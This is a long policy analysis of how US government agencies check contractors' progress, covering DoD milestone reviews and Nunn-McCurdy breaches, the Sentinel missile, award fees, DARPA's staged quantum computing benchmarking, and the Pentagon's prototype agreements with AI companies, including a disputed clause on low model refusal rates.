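| Milestone A | Work on the technology, often with competing prototypes | An approved military need, an analysis of alternatives, a first cost estimate and a plan to reduce technical risk |
| Milestone B | Full development | Key technologies that work in a relevant environment, a preliminary design review, an independent cost estimate and money in the five-year budget plan |
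| Milestone C | Production, at a low rate first | Development test results, a stable design, a workable manufacturing process and an updated cost estimate |

Operational tests, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions, mostly come after Milestone C. DoD builds a limited number of weapons for these tests and normally needs the results before it moves to full-rate production.

The acquisition chief of the Army, Navy or Air Force usually makes the decision at a milestone review, though the under secretary of defense for acquisition does so for some programmes. The decision therefore usually belongs to the service that asked for the weapon.

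Milestone B matters most. It is when DoD commits to full development and fixes a baseline for cost, schedule and performance. GAO thinks the technical standard for Milestone B is too low, because a programme can pass with technology demonstrated only in a "relevant" environment, which can be a laboratory that reproduces some operational conditions. GAO generally counts a technology as mature only when a prototype has worked in an operational environment, such as an aircraft in flight.

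### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

Once a programme has a baseline, the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires a further review if its costs rise too far. According to POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, the military service must notify Congress when a programme's costs are at least 15% over its current baseline, and the breach becomes critical at 25%. Congress later added thresholds of 30% and 50% over the original baseline, because programmes could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline. The F/A-22 fighter had reset its baseline 14 times by 2005, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005).

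The thresholds apply to the cost per unit, which can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose DoD plans to spend $20 billion developing an aircraft and $30 billion building 100 of them, or $500 million each. If it then decides to buy only 60, at the same production cost per aircraft, the total falls to $38 billion but the unit cost rises 27% to $633 million, which is enough for a critical breach.

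After a critical breach, the secretary of defense must end the programme unless he certifies to Congress that, among other things, it is essential to national security and no cheaper alternative would do. DoD must also analyse the root cause of the cost growth, a duty that the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* traces to a 2009 law. RAND notes that this analysis is part of a 60-day review. If the programme survives, DoD normally has to restructure it and withdraw its latest milestone approval.

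This is a strong gate in principle, because the programme ends unless a senior official acts to save it, but the review often comes too late to change much. The Congressional Research Service found that more than half of the breaches from 2012 to 2021 came after Milestone C, some of them because DoD had cut the number of units. An earlier study, GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found that nearly 40% came after the production decision and noted that a programme then has fewer options for restructuring. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) reports that analysts also complain that programme managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach.

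### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile based in silos across five western and midwestern states. The programme covers 659 missiles as well as new launch sites, control centres and communications. It passed Milestone B in September 2020, with Northrop Grumman as the prime contractor.

In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical breach in the Sentinel missile programme to Congress. DoD certified the programme to continue that July, and the under secretary for acquisition rescinded its Milestone B approval and baselines, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reported that the estimated cost is now at least $141 billion. That is about $214 million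 per missile, including the ground systems.

Much of the trouble was in the ground systems. The Air Force had planned to save money by converting the Minuteman silos, but concluded that the cost and schedule risks made this unachievable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, which summarises an official notice of October 2026. It now intends to build new silos and may buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). A cheap early test, such as converting one old silo before Milestone B, might have exposed the problem before DoD committed to the whole design.

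The Sentinel programme continued after losing its Milestone B approval. By September 2026 Northrop Grumman had assembled a full-size inert missile on a test pad in California, and the missile had completed its critical design review, which normally takes place during full development. The first flight is due in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. The Air Force brought the flight forward from March 2028 by deciding to launch from a pad above ground. The first launch from a silo will not take place until 2030.

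A new Milestone B decision could come in December 2026. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in September that it was on track for the decision. But when reporters asked about the cost, he replied, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). He added that he was comfortable with what he had seen and that the cost was within the range already discussed.

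In its July assessment, GAO counted only four of the programme's 15 critical technologies as mature. The Air Force plans to demonstrate most of them in flight and full-system tests after the December decision. About 18% of the software code was complete, and the total had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on the requirements. The environmental review of the new silos will not finish until spring 2028. If DoD approves Milestone B on schedule, it will again commit to full development before it knows whether some of the hardest parts will work.

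### Why reviews seldom end a programme

DoD can hardly threaten to stop Sentinel, because it has no other supplier. Boeing withdrew from the competition in 2019, which left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder for full development. A new contractor would need years to catch up, and DoD would have to keep the Minuteman III in service longer. That missile dates from the 1970s, and GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force still had no risk management plan for the move to Sentinel. NASA was in a much stronger position when it dropped Rocketplane Kistler in 2007, because SpaceX was still meeting its milestones.

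The contract reimburses Northrop Grumman's costs and adds a fee that shrinks as costs rise. Once the fee reaches its minimum, the government continues to pay the costs, so the company has little to lose from a further overrun unless DoD can credibly threaten to cancel.

Few weapons have several possible suppliers. The number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 after the Cold War to five for the most critical systems, according to the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. Even when two firms compete for the development contract, the loser usually disbands its team, so the department depends on the winner from then on. And the more the department has spent on a weapon, the cheaper it looks to finish, which makes each later review easier to pass.

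DoD also weakens its later gates by starting production before testing ends. The Air Force's T-7A trainer was due for a production decision in April 2026, but most of its development testing will not finish until April 2028. When GAO reviewed the programme, the escape system was not due to be fully qualified until after the production decision. The Air Force has gone further with the KC-46A refuelling aircraft. By January 2026, it had bought 173 and Boeing had delivered 101, although the remote vision system that helps the crew guide the refuelling boom still needed replacing. The full-rate production decision depends on fixing such faults, but with so many aircraft already bought, it can hardly serve as a test of whether to buy them.

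The Army's augmented-reality headsets show how badly this can turn out. Microsoft made almost 10,000 of them under the agreement described earlier. Soldiers disliked the first version in operational tests, and the Army never operationally tested the second. GAO reports that all of the headsets will stay in storage and none will reach troops.

### Programmes that DoD did cancel

DoD does sometimes stop. In 2004 the Army cancelled the Comanche helicopter, whose development cost had risen by 41%. GAO's 2026 assessment lists three more programmes that had ended, shrunk drastically or come close to cancellation:

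- The Army terminated the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years. Officials put the cost of ending the contract at $65 million.
- The Navy cut its order for Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two after more than five years of trouble with the design.
- The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, the ground control system for new GPS satellites, after 13 years and more than $7 billion. DoD had not made a final decision by March 2026.

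GAO attributes all three outcomes to delays caused by development problems the programmes could not overcome. But the formal reviews had not stopped them sooner. OCX had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach in 2016, and DoD certified it to continue. The Army ended the Booker as part of a wider reorganisation, and the Navy secretary cut the frigate order. New leaders with new priorities may find it easier to end a programme than the officials who have approved it at each review.

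The frigate programme also shows that a government can still depend on a supplier after cutting the supplier's product. The Navy plans to spend $2 billion on other work for the shipyard and on training and keeping its workers. This makes sense if the Navy will need the yard again, but it means the shipbuilder loses much less from a failed programme than the size of the cut suggests.

### Award fees for poor results

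Between milestone reviews, DoD has tried to influence contractors with award fees, which officials can pay on top of costs or withhold after judging the firm's performance. In principle, these fees give the government leverage every few months without a threat of cancellation. GAO's 2005 report tested this idea on a random sample of 93 contracts with award fees, formula-based incentive fees or both.

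It found that contractors received nearly all the money whatever happened to the programme. The median contract had paid 90% of the available award fee, and DoD had paid an estimated $8 billion in total. Officials withheld the whole fee in only 1% of evaluation periods. Four troubled programmes accounted for $1.7 billion of the payments to their main contractors:

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid | Share of available fee |
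|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | $203 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | $849 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | 30% | 11 months | $494 million | 100% |
| SBIRS High satellites | 99.5% | More than 12 months | $160 million | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter's 100% reflects a practice called rollover, in which officials moved an unearned fee into a later period so that the contractor could try again to earn it. About half of award-fee contracts allowed rollover. When they used it, officials carried forward an average of 86% of the unearned money. They defended the practice as a way to keep leverage, but a firm that expects a second chance has less reason to perform well the first time.

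The criteria were often flawed too. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management qualities such as responsiveness to officials and the accuracy of proposals. A contractor could do well on these and still deliver the ship late. By contrast, the Airborne Laser programme tied its fee to a successful demonstration of the weapon, which made the fee much more like a milestone payment.

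A contractor may have deserved high fees even on a failing programme. DoD often caused the overruns by setting unrealistic budgets or changing its requirements, and an official might fairly reward a firm for coping well. However, DoD could not show that the fees worked, because it had never collected the data to find out.

DoD accepted some of GAO's criticism but maintained that it was fair to pay part of the fee for satisfactory work. Congress cut nearly $65 million from one year's Joint Strike Fighter budget because of rolled-over fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. In 2009, new federal purchasing rules banned rollover, barred award fees for unsatisfactory work and required agencies to link fees to cost, schedule and technical results.

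### The reforms of November 2025

Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced an overhaul of weapons buying on 7 November 2025 and renamed the process the Warfighting Acquisition System. DoD, now also called the Department of War, wants officials to accept more risk and to replace a culture of compliance with one of speed.

Several of the changes reduce the evidence required of a programme or the outside scrutiny it faces. Experiments and demonstrations will replace the analysis of alternatives, the long study that has traditionally preceded Milestone A. DoD will have fewer officials overseeing tests, although it plans to hire more testers and invest in test ranges. New portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programmes, will be able to move money and adjust a weapon's features. The U.S. Air Force named its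 first five immediately, according to its *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*.

Other changes add checks. Portfolio scorecards are supposed to provide continuous performance data, and GAO notes that DoD intends to use technology maturation plans to oversee programmes on its fast-track route. On balance, the reforms require less proof before a programme starts and more monitoring afterwards. Milestone B still matters, since Sentinel needs a new approval.

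How DoD uses these powers will determine whether it finds it easier to stop failing programmes. An executive who can move money from a failing programme to a better one has more reason to end it than a manager who would lose their only programme. Having more suppliers would also help. But DoD plans to offer companies bigger and longer deals so that they will invest in factories, which makes it more expensive to change plans later. In *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, Steptoe expects the changes to let in new companies but not to resolve existing system monopolies. Sentinel will therefore probably have one supplier for as long as it lasts.

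### Speed and evidence

The main argument for fewer gates is that the present system is slow. According to GAO, major programmes take an average of more than 12 years from their start to deliver a first usable capability. By then the threat may have changed, and troops have spent those years with old equipment. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, an article in an acquisition newsletter, says that commanders rely on 30-year-old systems that are often ready for use less than half the time, while promising prototypes rarely reach the field. The Air Force similarly defends early production of the T-7A by pointing out that the trainer it will replace is 60 years old.

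Whether to start production before testing ends depends partly on the expected cost of each choice. In an invented example, waiting for the tests would take two years and keeping the old aircraft flying would cost an extra $200 million a year, so waiting would cost $400 million. If there is a 50% chance that the tests will reveal a fault, and the fault would cost $600 million to repair on aircraft already built, starting early has an expected cost of $300 million and is the better choice. If the fault would instead make the aircraft useless and waste $1.5 billion, the expected cost is $750 million and DoD should wait. The Army's headsets were closer to the second case.

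Since 2018, DoD has put some programmes on a faster route with fewer formal gates, called the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to produce a working prototype or fielded equipment within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes it had reviewed entered this route with immature technology. Eight of those 18 were still on it, and seven of the eight had yet to mature their technology. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after it joined. The F-15EX fighter, which started with proven technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

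This comparison is only suggestive, because the F-15EX is a new version of an old aircraft and would have been easier to build under any rules. Immature technology also does not always cause long delays. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, began full development with immature technology, yet the date for its first capability slipped by only four months in the past year.

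GAO blames the slow pace partly on DoD's habit of fixing detailed requirements years in advance and then measuring contractors against them. It would prefer DoD to copy leading companies rather than add more traditional gates. These companies build a basic version, test it with users and decide repeatedly whether the results justify further investment. DoD would then make decisions more often, with less money at stake in each. This approach suits software and drones better than a nuclear missile such as Sentinel, whose managers considered starting with a basic version but chose to deliver the full system in increments.

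GAO and the reformers therefore disagree mostly about where to develop unproven technology. GAO wants DoD to mature it separately, so that one difficult component cannot delay a whole weapon. In July 2026, GAO recommended that programmes on the fast route either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts elsewhere. DoD agreed, but it had also agreed to many related GAO recommendations since 2022 and had not yet fully carried them out.

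## DARPA's staged test of quantum computing companies

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024. The staged programme mainly buys information, paying companies to let government experts examine their plans for a useful quantum computer. The companies and their investors provide most of the money for developing the machines. Joe Altepeter, the physicist who designed the programme, said it was not meant to pay for technology that the private sector was already developing, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans ‘major expansion’ of quantum computing push next month* (2025).

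A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which follow the laws of quantum mechanics. In principle it could finish some calculations that no ordinary computer could. Altepeter told AFCEA, an association for defence technology professionals, that he was most excited about simulating new anti-corrosion coatings. But qubits are prone to frequent errors, and companies disagree about what to build them from. Some use superconducting circuits, and others use single atoms, particles of light or electrons in silicon.

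The government wants to know early if any of these approaches will work, because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that federal networks rely on. In October 2026, GAO reported that none of the 24 major agencies it had reviewed was fully prepared for that threat, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*.

### What each stage examines

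A company applies with a short written summary. If DARPA invites the company to continue, it gives a one-hour presentation and then answers questions for two hours. The table shows the terms in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), the latest call for new entrants.

| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the concept plausible? | Can the research plan produce the machine? | Will the machine work as designed? |
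| Evidence | A report on the complete design | The plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | Components, prototypes and access to laboratories |
| Length | Six months | About 12 months | Varies by company; DARPA's estimate is 36 months |
| Maximum payment | $1 million | $15 million | $300 million |
| Limit tied to the company's spending | None | For $10 million of the total, a third of its annual development costs | Half of its development costs in each year |

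In Stage A, DARPA pays up to $150,000 after an opening meeting, $500,000 after a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for the final report. To meet these milestones, a company must hand over and explain its design, but it does not have to prove that the design works. DARPA offers Stage B at its own discretion, so a company can earn the full amount and still not advance.

The spending limit in Stage C keeps DARPA from becoming a company's main source of development money. To collect the full $300 million, a company would have to spend at least $600 million on its machine over the same period.

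DARPA divides the examiners into three groups, according to Stoutimore's (2025) slides, *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*. Physicists investigate the hardest scientific claims. Systems engineers check the whole design against 50 items, covering matters such as error correction, costs and suppliers, and grade each item on a five-step scale. A third group estimates what the machine's calculations would be worth. When HHS signed the contract for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, it had no comparable scale for judging how mature the vaccine was.

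By July 2025 the team had more than 293 experts, many part-time, from 11 organisations besides DARPA. The experts include staff from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and other government-funded research centres. Altepeter wanted examiners with no financial stake in the outcome, and DARPA may refuse to fund an organisation as a developer if it also works as an examiner. In Stage C the examiners work in the companies' laboratories and also test some components in their own. DARPA therefore relies much less than most funders on companies' own accounts of their progress.

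### How many companies have advanced

A pilot programme began in 2023 with four companies, and two of them, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, reached the final stage in February 2025. DARPA then chose 18 companies for Stage A, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA adds 18 companies to spooky science Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). The last column comes from DARPA's list of active participants.

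| Stage | Companies that entered | Companies that moved on | Active on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4 | 2, to Stage C | – |
| A | 18 chosen by April 2025, with later additions | 11, by November 2025 | 2 |
| B | 11 | 4, in October 2026 | 7 |
| C | 6 | None so far | 6 |

The four newcomers to Stage C were IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and the Australian firm Diraq. Google and Quandela, which joined the programme later than most, were still in Stage A.

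The number of companies that have failed is harder to determine. Seven of the 18, including Rigetti and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, did not enter Stage B with the first group in 2025. But DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) explains that companies started at different times and that more might follow. The list of active participants also leaves out any company that has finished one stage and is waiting for its next contract. Rejected companies can also return. DARPA dropped Atom Computing from the pilot, but the company re-entered through Stage A and had reached Stage C by October 2026.

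DARPA does not treat the programme as a competition, and all the companies could pass. But DARPA may still have to choose between them because of its budget. Funding six companies up to the ceiling would cost $1.8 billion, not including examiners' pay, and in early 2025 Altepeter was planning for a programme of "$1 billion-plus". He was already worried that too many companies would qualify.

### Judging a machine by its value

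A company succeeds if it can show a path to a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost by 2033. Suppose one company plans a machine with 10,000 qubits that costs $2 billion, and another plans one with 2,000 more reliable qubits that costs $400 million. If both would perform the same calculations, worth $500 million to chemical companies, only the smaller machine passes. (These figures are invented.)

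A company's own technical measures would have favoured the larger machine. Altepeter compared relying on such measures to judging a space programme by the greatest height it has reached, which would rank a fraud on a ladder above engineers testing a rocket motor on the ground. Atom Computing, for example, announced an array of 1,180 qubits in October 2023, one of the largest at the time, but DARPA did not take the company into the pilot's next phase, according to PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, an analysis by the consultant Marin Ivezic.

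Error rates can mislead in the same way. In 2025 PsiQuantum, which computes with particles of light, reported that an operation linking two qubits was 99.22% accurate. Ivezic points out that this figure counts only the cases in which the detectors registered the particles. Lost particles are one of the main obstacles to a reliable machine of this type. A company that uses trapped atoms has different problems and reports different figures, but DARPA can compare the two companies by using a value in dollars.

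The value is still difficult to estimate. DARPA expects each company to propose its own way of calculating it, which gives the company a chance to overstate it, although the examiners make their own estimates. DARPA also acknowledges that for most suggested uses, nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best ordinary one. If ordinary computers become able to do the same chemistry calculations cheaply, even a quantum computer that works perfectly could be worth less than it cost.

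### Why companies open their plans

Money explains little of the early interest. DARPA suggested that every company ask for $1 million in Stage A, and some asked for less.

The terms also make disclosure fairly safe. DARPA may use a company's detailed design data only to examine the concept. Without the company's permission, it cannot share the data outside the examining team or let anyone manufacture from it. The company can generally publish its own results and sell to whomever it likes. These terms keep K, the cost of complying in the earlier inequality, low, so even a firm with many customers and plenty of private money has reason to accept. A similar arrangement might appeal to AI companies.

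One benefit is expert criticism. PsiQuantum (2026) said that DARPA's scrutiny had significantly strengthened its plans. The company had hosted dozens of experts, demonstrated components and handed over prototype designs. It said this while announcing a new $125 million agreement with DARPA, so it had reason to praise the agency, and it did not name anything it had changed. But it had given DARPA's examiners access for more than three years, which suggests that it found the arrangement worthwhile.

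Credibility with investors probably matters more. "It is really hard to evaluate a top-flight quantum computing company", Altepeter said in a video quoted by The Washington Times (2024), and few investors could assemble a team like DARPA's. Companies certainly advertise their selection:

- IBM said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength" of its path.
- Quandela said that its selection for Stage A reflected the "progress and maturity" of its approach, before it had completed any stage.
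- IonQ's chief executive called Stage C "meaningful validation" when he presented the company's results to investors, IonQ (2026) reported.

IonQ also reported in a securities filing that the agreement could be worth $300 million, according to secwatch.observer's summary, *IonQ posts record 3Q26 revenue of $173.8M, up 336%* (2026). The company had sold new shares on 16 October, nine days after DARPA announced the selection. Including the proceeds, it had $3.7 billion in cash and investments, about 12 times the most DARPA could pay it.

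The timing is consistent with selection helping a company raise money, but does not prove that it does. IonQ's quarterly revenue had more than quadrupled in a year, partly because of a chip factory business, so the company might have sold the shares anyway. A proper test would compare companies that narrowly advanced with those that narrowly missed, as Howell did for small-business awards. But DARPA does not publish its scores, and about 20 companies would be too few.

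### Access to government business

DARPA also offers to help companies sell to the rest of government. Altepeter told Breaking Defense that if a company convinced his team, he would advocate for it "in rooms you can't go". A company that completes a prototype OTA may also receive follow-on production work without a new competition.

So far there is little evidence that selection brings in other federal money. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce signed letters of intent to give nine companies more than $2 billion for quantum technology in return for minority stakes, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Unveils $2B Quantum Push Under CHIPS Act*. PsiQuantum, then in Stage C, was to receive $100 million, but so were Rigetti, which had not advanced beyond Stage A, and D-Wave and Infleqtion, which were in neither Stage B nor Stage C. Microsoft, the other company in Stage C at the time, was not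 among the nine.

Britain links its funding more explicitly to a later purchase. According to IonQ (2026), which won a first-phase contract, Britain's ProQure programme pays companies up to £14 million each in a first phase and up to £75 million in a second, and the government has indicated that it may spend up to £1 billion on large quantum computers after 2030. Each first-phase project must also deliver a working machine that outsiders can program, so the public gets something it can use even if the company does not advance.

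### Secret results and public endorsements

DARPA announces which companies have advanced but keeps most of what it has learned about them confidential. Its main public finding, reached by October 2026, is that it is more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA (2024) said the agency had started out sceptical that anyone could ever build a large, reliable one. The change is notable because the team set out to eliminate companies, but outsiders cannot check the evidence behind it.

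Secrecy makes it easier for companies to overstate their progress. Microsoft is trying to build a topological qubit, which would store information in an unusual state of matter that resists errors. In June 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, who argued that Microsoft had not demonstrated the basic physics for even one such qubit. Microsoft's Chetan Nayak responded partly by pointing out that DARPA had moved the company into the final stage after evaluating its published and private results.

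Ivezic calls this a category error because Stage C exists to test such claims, and he is right about its purpose. In a video quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Altepeter said that Stage C would end either with proof that a concept does not work or with a case for the government to buy the machine. No company has reached that point. Microsoft and PsiQuantum entered Stage C before IBM because the pilot had started earlier and had looked for approaches that others had neglected, so the order of entry did not show whose machine was closest to working. DARPA may have seen convincing private data from Microsoft, but other physicists haven't seen any such data and can't assess it.

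DARPA is partly to blame for this confusion. It promises to champion the companies that convince it, so it cannot reasonably expect investors to treat its selections as neutral. Six days after the October announcement, finanzen.at's *DARPA Just Revealed the 2 Best Quantum Computing Stocks to Buy Now* (2026) presented the selections as a stock tip. DARPA could publish a short statement of what it has and has not verified at each stage without revealing any company's design.

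Larger payments also blur the line between verification and development. PostQuantum's *PsiQuantum's $125 Million DARPA Deal Buys Verification* (2026) describes that agreement as paying to test whether the design works. PsiQuantum said the money would also help it invest in infrastructure at its sites in California and Illinois. A payment that can cover up to half of a company's development costs is partly push funding.

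Even at that level, DARPA gains little control. It can examine a machine, but the published terms give it no say over when or to whom the company sells its machines. Its main sanction is to stop paying. IonQ's agreement runs through 2029, and money beyond the initial obligation depends on future budgets and DARPA's decisions. If DARPA withheld that money to demand a change in the product, IonQ could refuse and fund the work itself, although it would have to explain to investors why it had left the programme.

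## The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI companies

In the summer of 2025, DoD signed prototype agreements with four companies that build general-purpose AI: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. Each agreement was an OTA with a $200 million ceiling, and DoD obligated about $2 million on signing. Like the quantum companies in DARPA's programme, all four had other funding. Less than a year later, DoD was trying to shut Anthropic out of government work because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its model.

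### What DoD knows about its prototype agreements

DoD's obligations under OTAs grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO. Obligations between 2021 and 2024 totalled $62.9 billion, 90% of it for prototypes. In March 2025 the defense secretary made OTAs the default for programmes on DoD's software route, and in April an executive order told the department to prefer them more widely. The AI agreements followed within months.

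Firms often sign prototype agreements in the hope of follow-on production, but DoD does not know how often prototypes lead to purchases. This is because it can buy the finished product through either a production OTA or a standard contract, and it reliably tracks only the production OTAs. These came to about $2 billion in fiscal year 2024, compared with more than $16 billion for prototypes.

DoD asks its contracting officials to report by hand, once a year, the standard production contracts that grew out of prototype agreements. In the report for fiscal year 2023, GAO counted 48 agreements listed as such contracts, but only seven were standard production contracts, and most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request. They had also discussed changing the main procurement database to capture the information, but had not made it a priority.

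The low figure for production does not prove that most prototypes fail, because it omits the standard contracts and a prototype funded this year may not lead to a purchase for several years. Companies still have no official success rate to use when deciding what conditions to accept for the chance of a large order.

The 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, all of which had used prototype OTAs, were not a representative sample, but they show how varied the routes into service are:

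| How DoD planned to put the system into use | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Standard contracts, after more development and testing | 10 |
| Prototype agreements alone | 2 |
| Follow-on production without a new competition | 2 |
| Undecided or cancelled | 4 |

Only two programmes planned to use the power to buy without a new competition, although lawyers and officials often present it as a main attraction of OTAs. Both valued it for the time it would save. Officials at one of them, a Space Force project to build command software for missile-warning satellites, said that choosing suppliers through an OTA had also taken two or three months less than the five they had expected.

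The cancelled system was a longer-range version of the Army's existing howitzer, developed under an OTA signed in 2019. Tests showed that the new turret and barrel could not withstand repeated firing. The Army paused testing in December 2022 and ended the project. The gate worked as intended because the test results were unambiguous.

Reaching production does not prove that a prototype worked, either. DoD signed a prototype OTA in 2018 for a computer system to run background checks on federal staff, and planned to have it fully in use by 2019. The system ran late, but DoD still awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had obligated $324 million under it by April 2025.

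DoD does not fully know who receives its OTA money. About 94% of its OTA obligations went to agreements in which nontraditional contractors played a significant part, but DoD cannot tell how much of that $59 billion reached them. Half of the prototype money passes through consortia, groups of suppliers that a management organisation runs for the government. In 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked, officials listed the management organisation as the vendor instead of the company doing the work. DoD avoided this problem with the AI companies by contracting with them directly.

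### One per cent of the ceiling

OpenAI signed the first of these agreements in June 2025. DoD announced an agreement "with a value of $200,000,000" but obligated $1,999,998 at award, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal awards. That was 1% of the ceiling, compared with about 6% for the Army's headsets.

The other three awards followed in July on the same terms. HigherGov lists them as Other Transaction Agreements HQ08832590014 for Anthropic, HQ08832590013 for Google and HQ08832590015 for AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably the xAI agreement. Across the four agreements, DoD had announced $800 million and committed just under $8 million.

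The remaining $198 million in each agreement may not have been contract options. HigherGov lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as about $2 million, a figure that would normally include any options. This suggests that the ceiling left room to add work later, at prices the two sides had yet to negotiate. If so, the companies had a less definite prospect of further money than the vaccine firms did, since Moderna's contract fixed the price of up to 400 million further doses.

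By 31 March 2026, the end date in OpenAI's entry had moved a year later, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by $1. The total obligated was still about $2 million. HigherGov gives no reason for the extra dollar, but it looks more like paperwork for the extension than payment for work.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's task had grown much larger. On 27 February, DoD and OpenAI amended the agreement to let the military use the company's models on its classified networks. The public record shows no new tranche for this work, so no publicly known milestone payment persuaded OpenAI to take it on. DoD might be paying through other contracts, some of them secret, so the true sum could be much larger.

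The amendment also made it harder to distinguish a prototype from a product in use. OpenAI moved from prototype to classified deployment by amending an existing agreement, and a Google spokesperson described the company's later classified deal as an amendment too, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An amendment is quicker than a new award, and it lets DoD start using a system without showing that the prototype was successfully completed, which is the statutory test for follow-on production.

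### What the companies agreed to tell DoD

Much of what is known about the agreements' terms comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which the news site obtained with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions.

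All four agreements included information-sharing tasks. The companies were to:

- brief DoD on how well their most advanced models perform and where the technology is heading;
- comment on the department's own plans for adopting AI;
- join its staff in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis on paper;
- forecast the risks of their next models, so that DoD could avoid "strategic surprise".

Google was also to brief officials on how foreign adversaries use AI.

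These tasks could be valuable to a government that otherwise learns about a new model when the public does. They also required little extra work, because an AI company already tests its models and thinks about their dangers, and it can prepare a briefing without changing its product or delaying a release. In return, the company could receive test data for military problems, briefings on operations and threats, and DoD's plans for buying AI, which any company hoping to sell to the department would want to see anyway. K, the cost of complying, was therefore close to zero and perhaps negative, which helps explain why companies with many customers accepted the tasks for $2 million.

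But companies choose and present most of this information themselves. DARPA sends examiners into the laboratories of quantum companies, and BARDA has a legal right to all data from the work it funds. The published parts of the AI agreements contain nothing comparable, though the redacted parts might. DoD can easily verify that a company has held a briefing or a seminar, but that doesn't show whether the company left out an embarrassing result.

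Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She thought their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suited the companies. She had raised a related concern about DoD's work with these companies in DefenseScoop, arguing that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems.

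Khlaaf is right that DoD should not rely on the forecasts alone. But companies know things about unreleased models that outside testers don't, so the forecasts are useful for deciding what DoD should test.

OpenAI's February amendment may have gone further. It has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. These engineers would see how the military uses the models, so OpenAI may learn at least as much about DoD as DoD learns about OpenAI.

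### The disputed clause on refusals

Companies train their models to refuse some requests. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A military customer may find such refusals a nuisance or a danger, and one of the released documents suggests that DoD tried to have them reduced.

The document is a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

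OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. DoD's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with the company.

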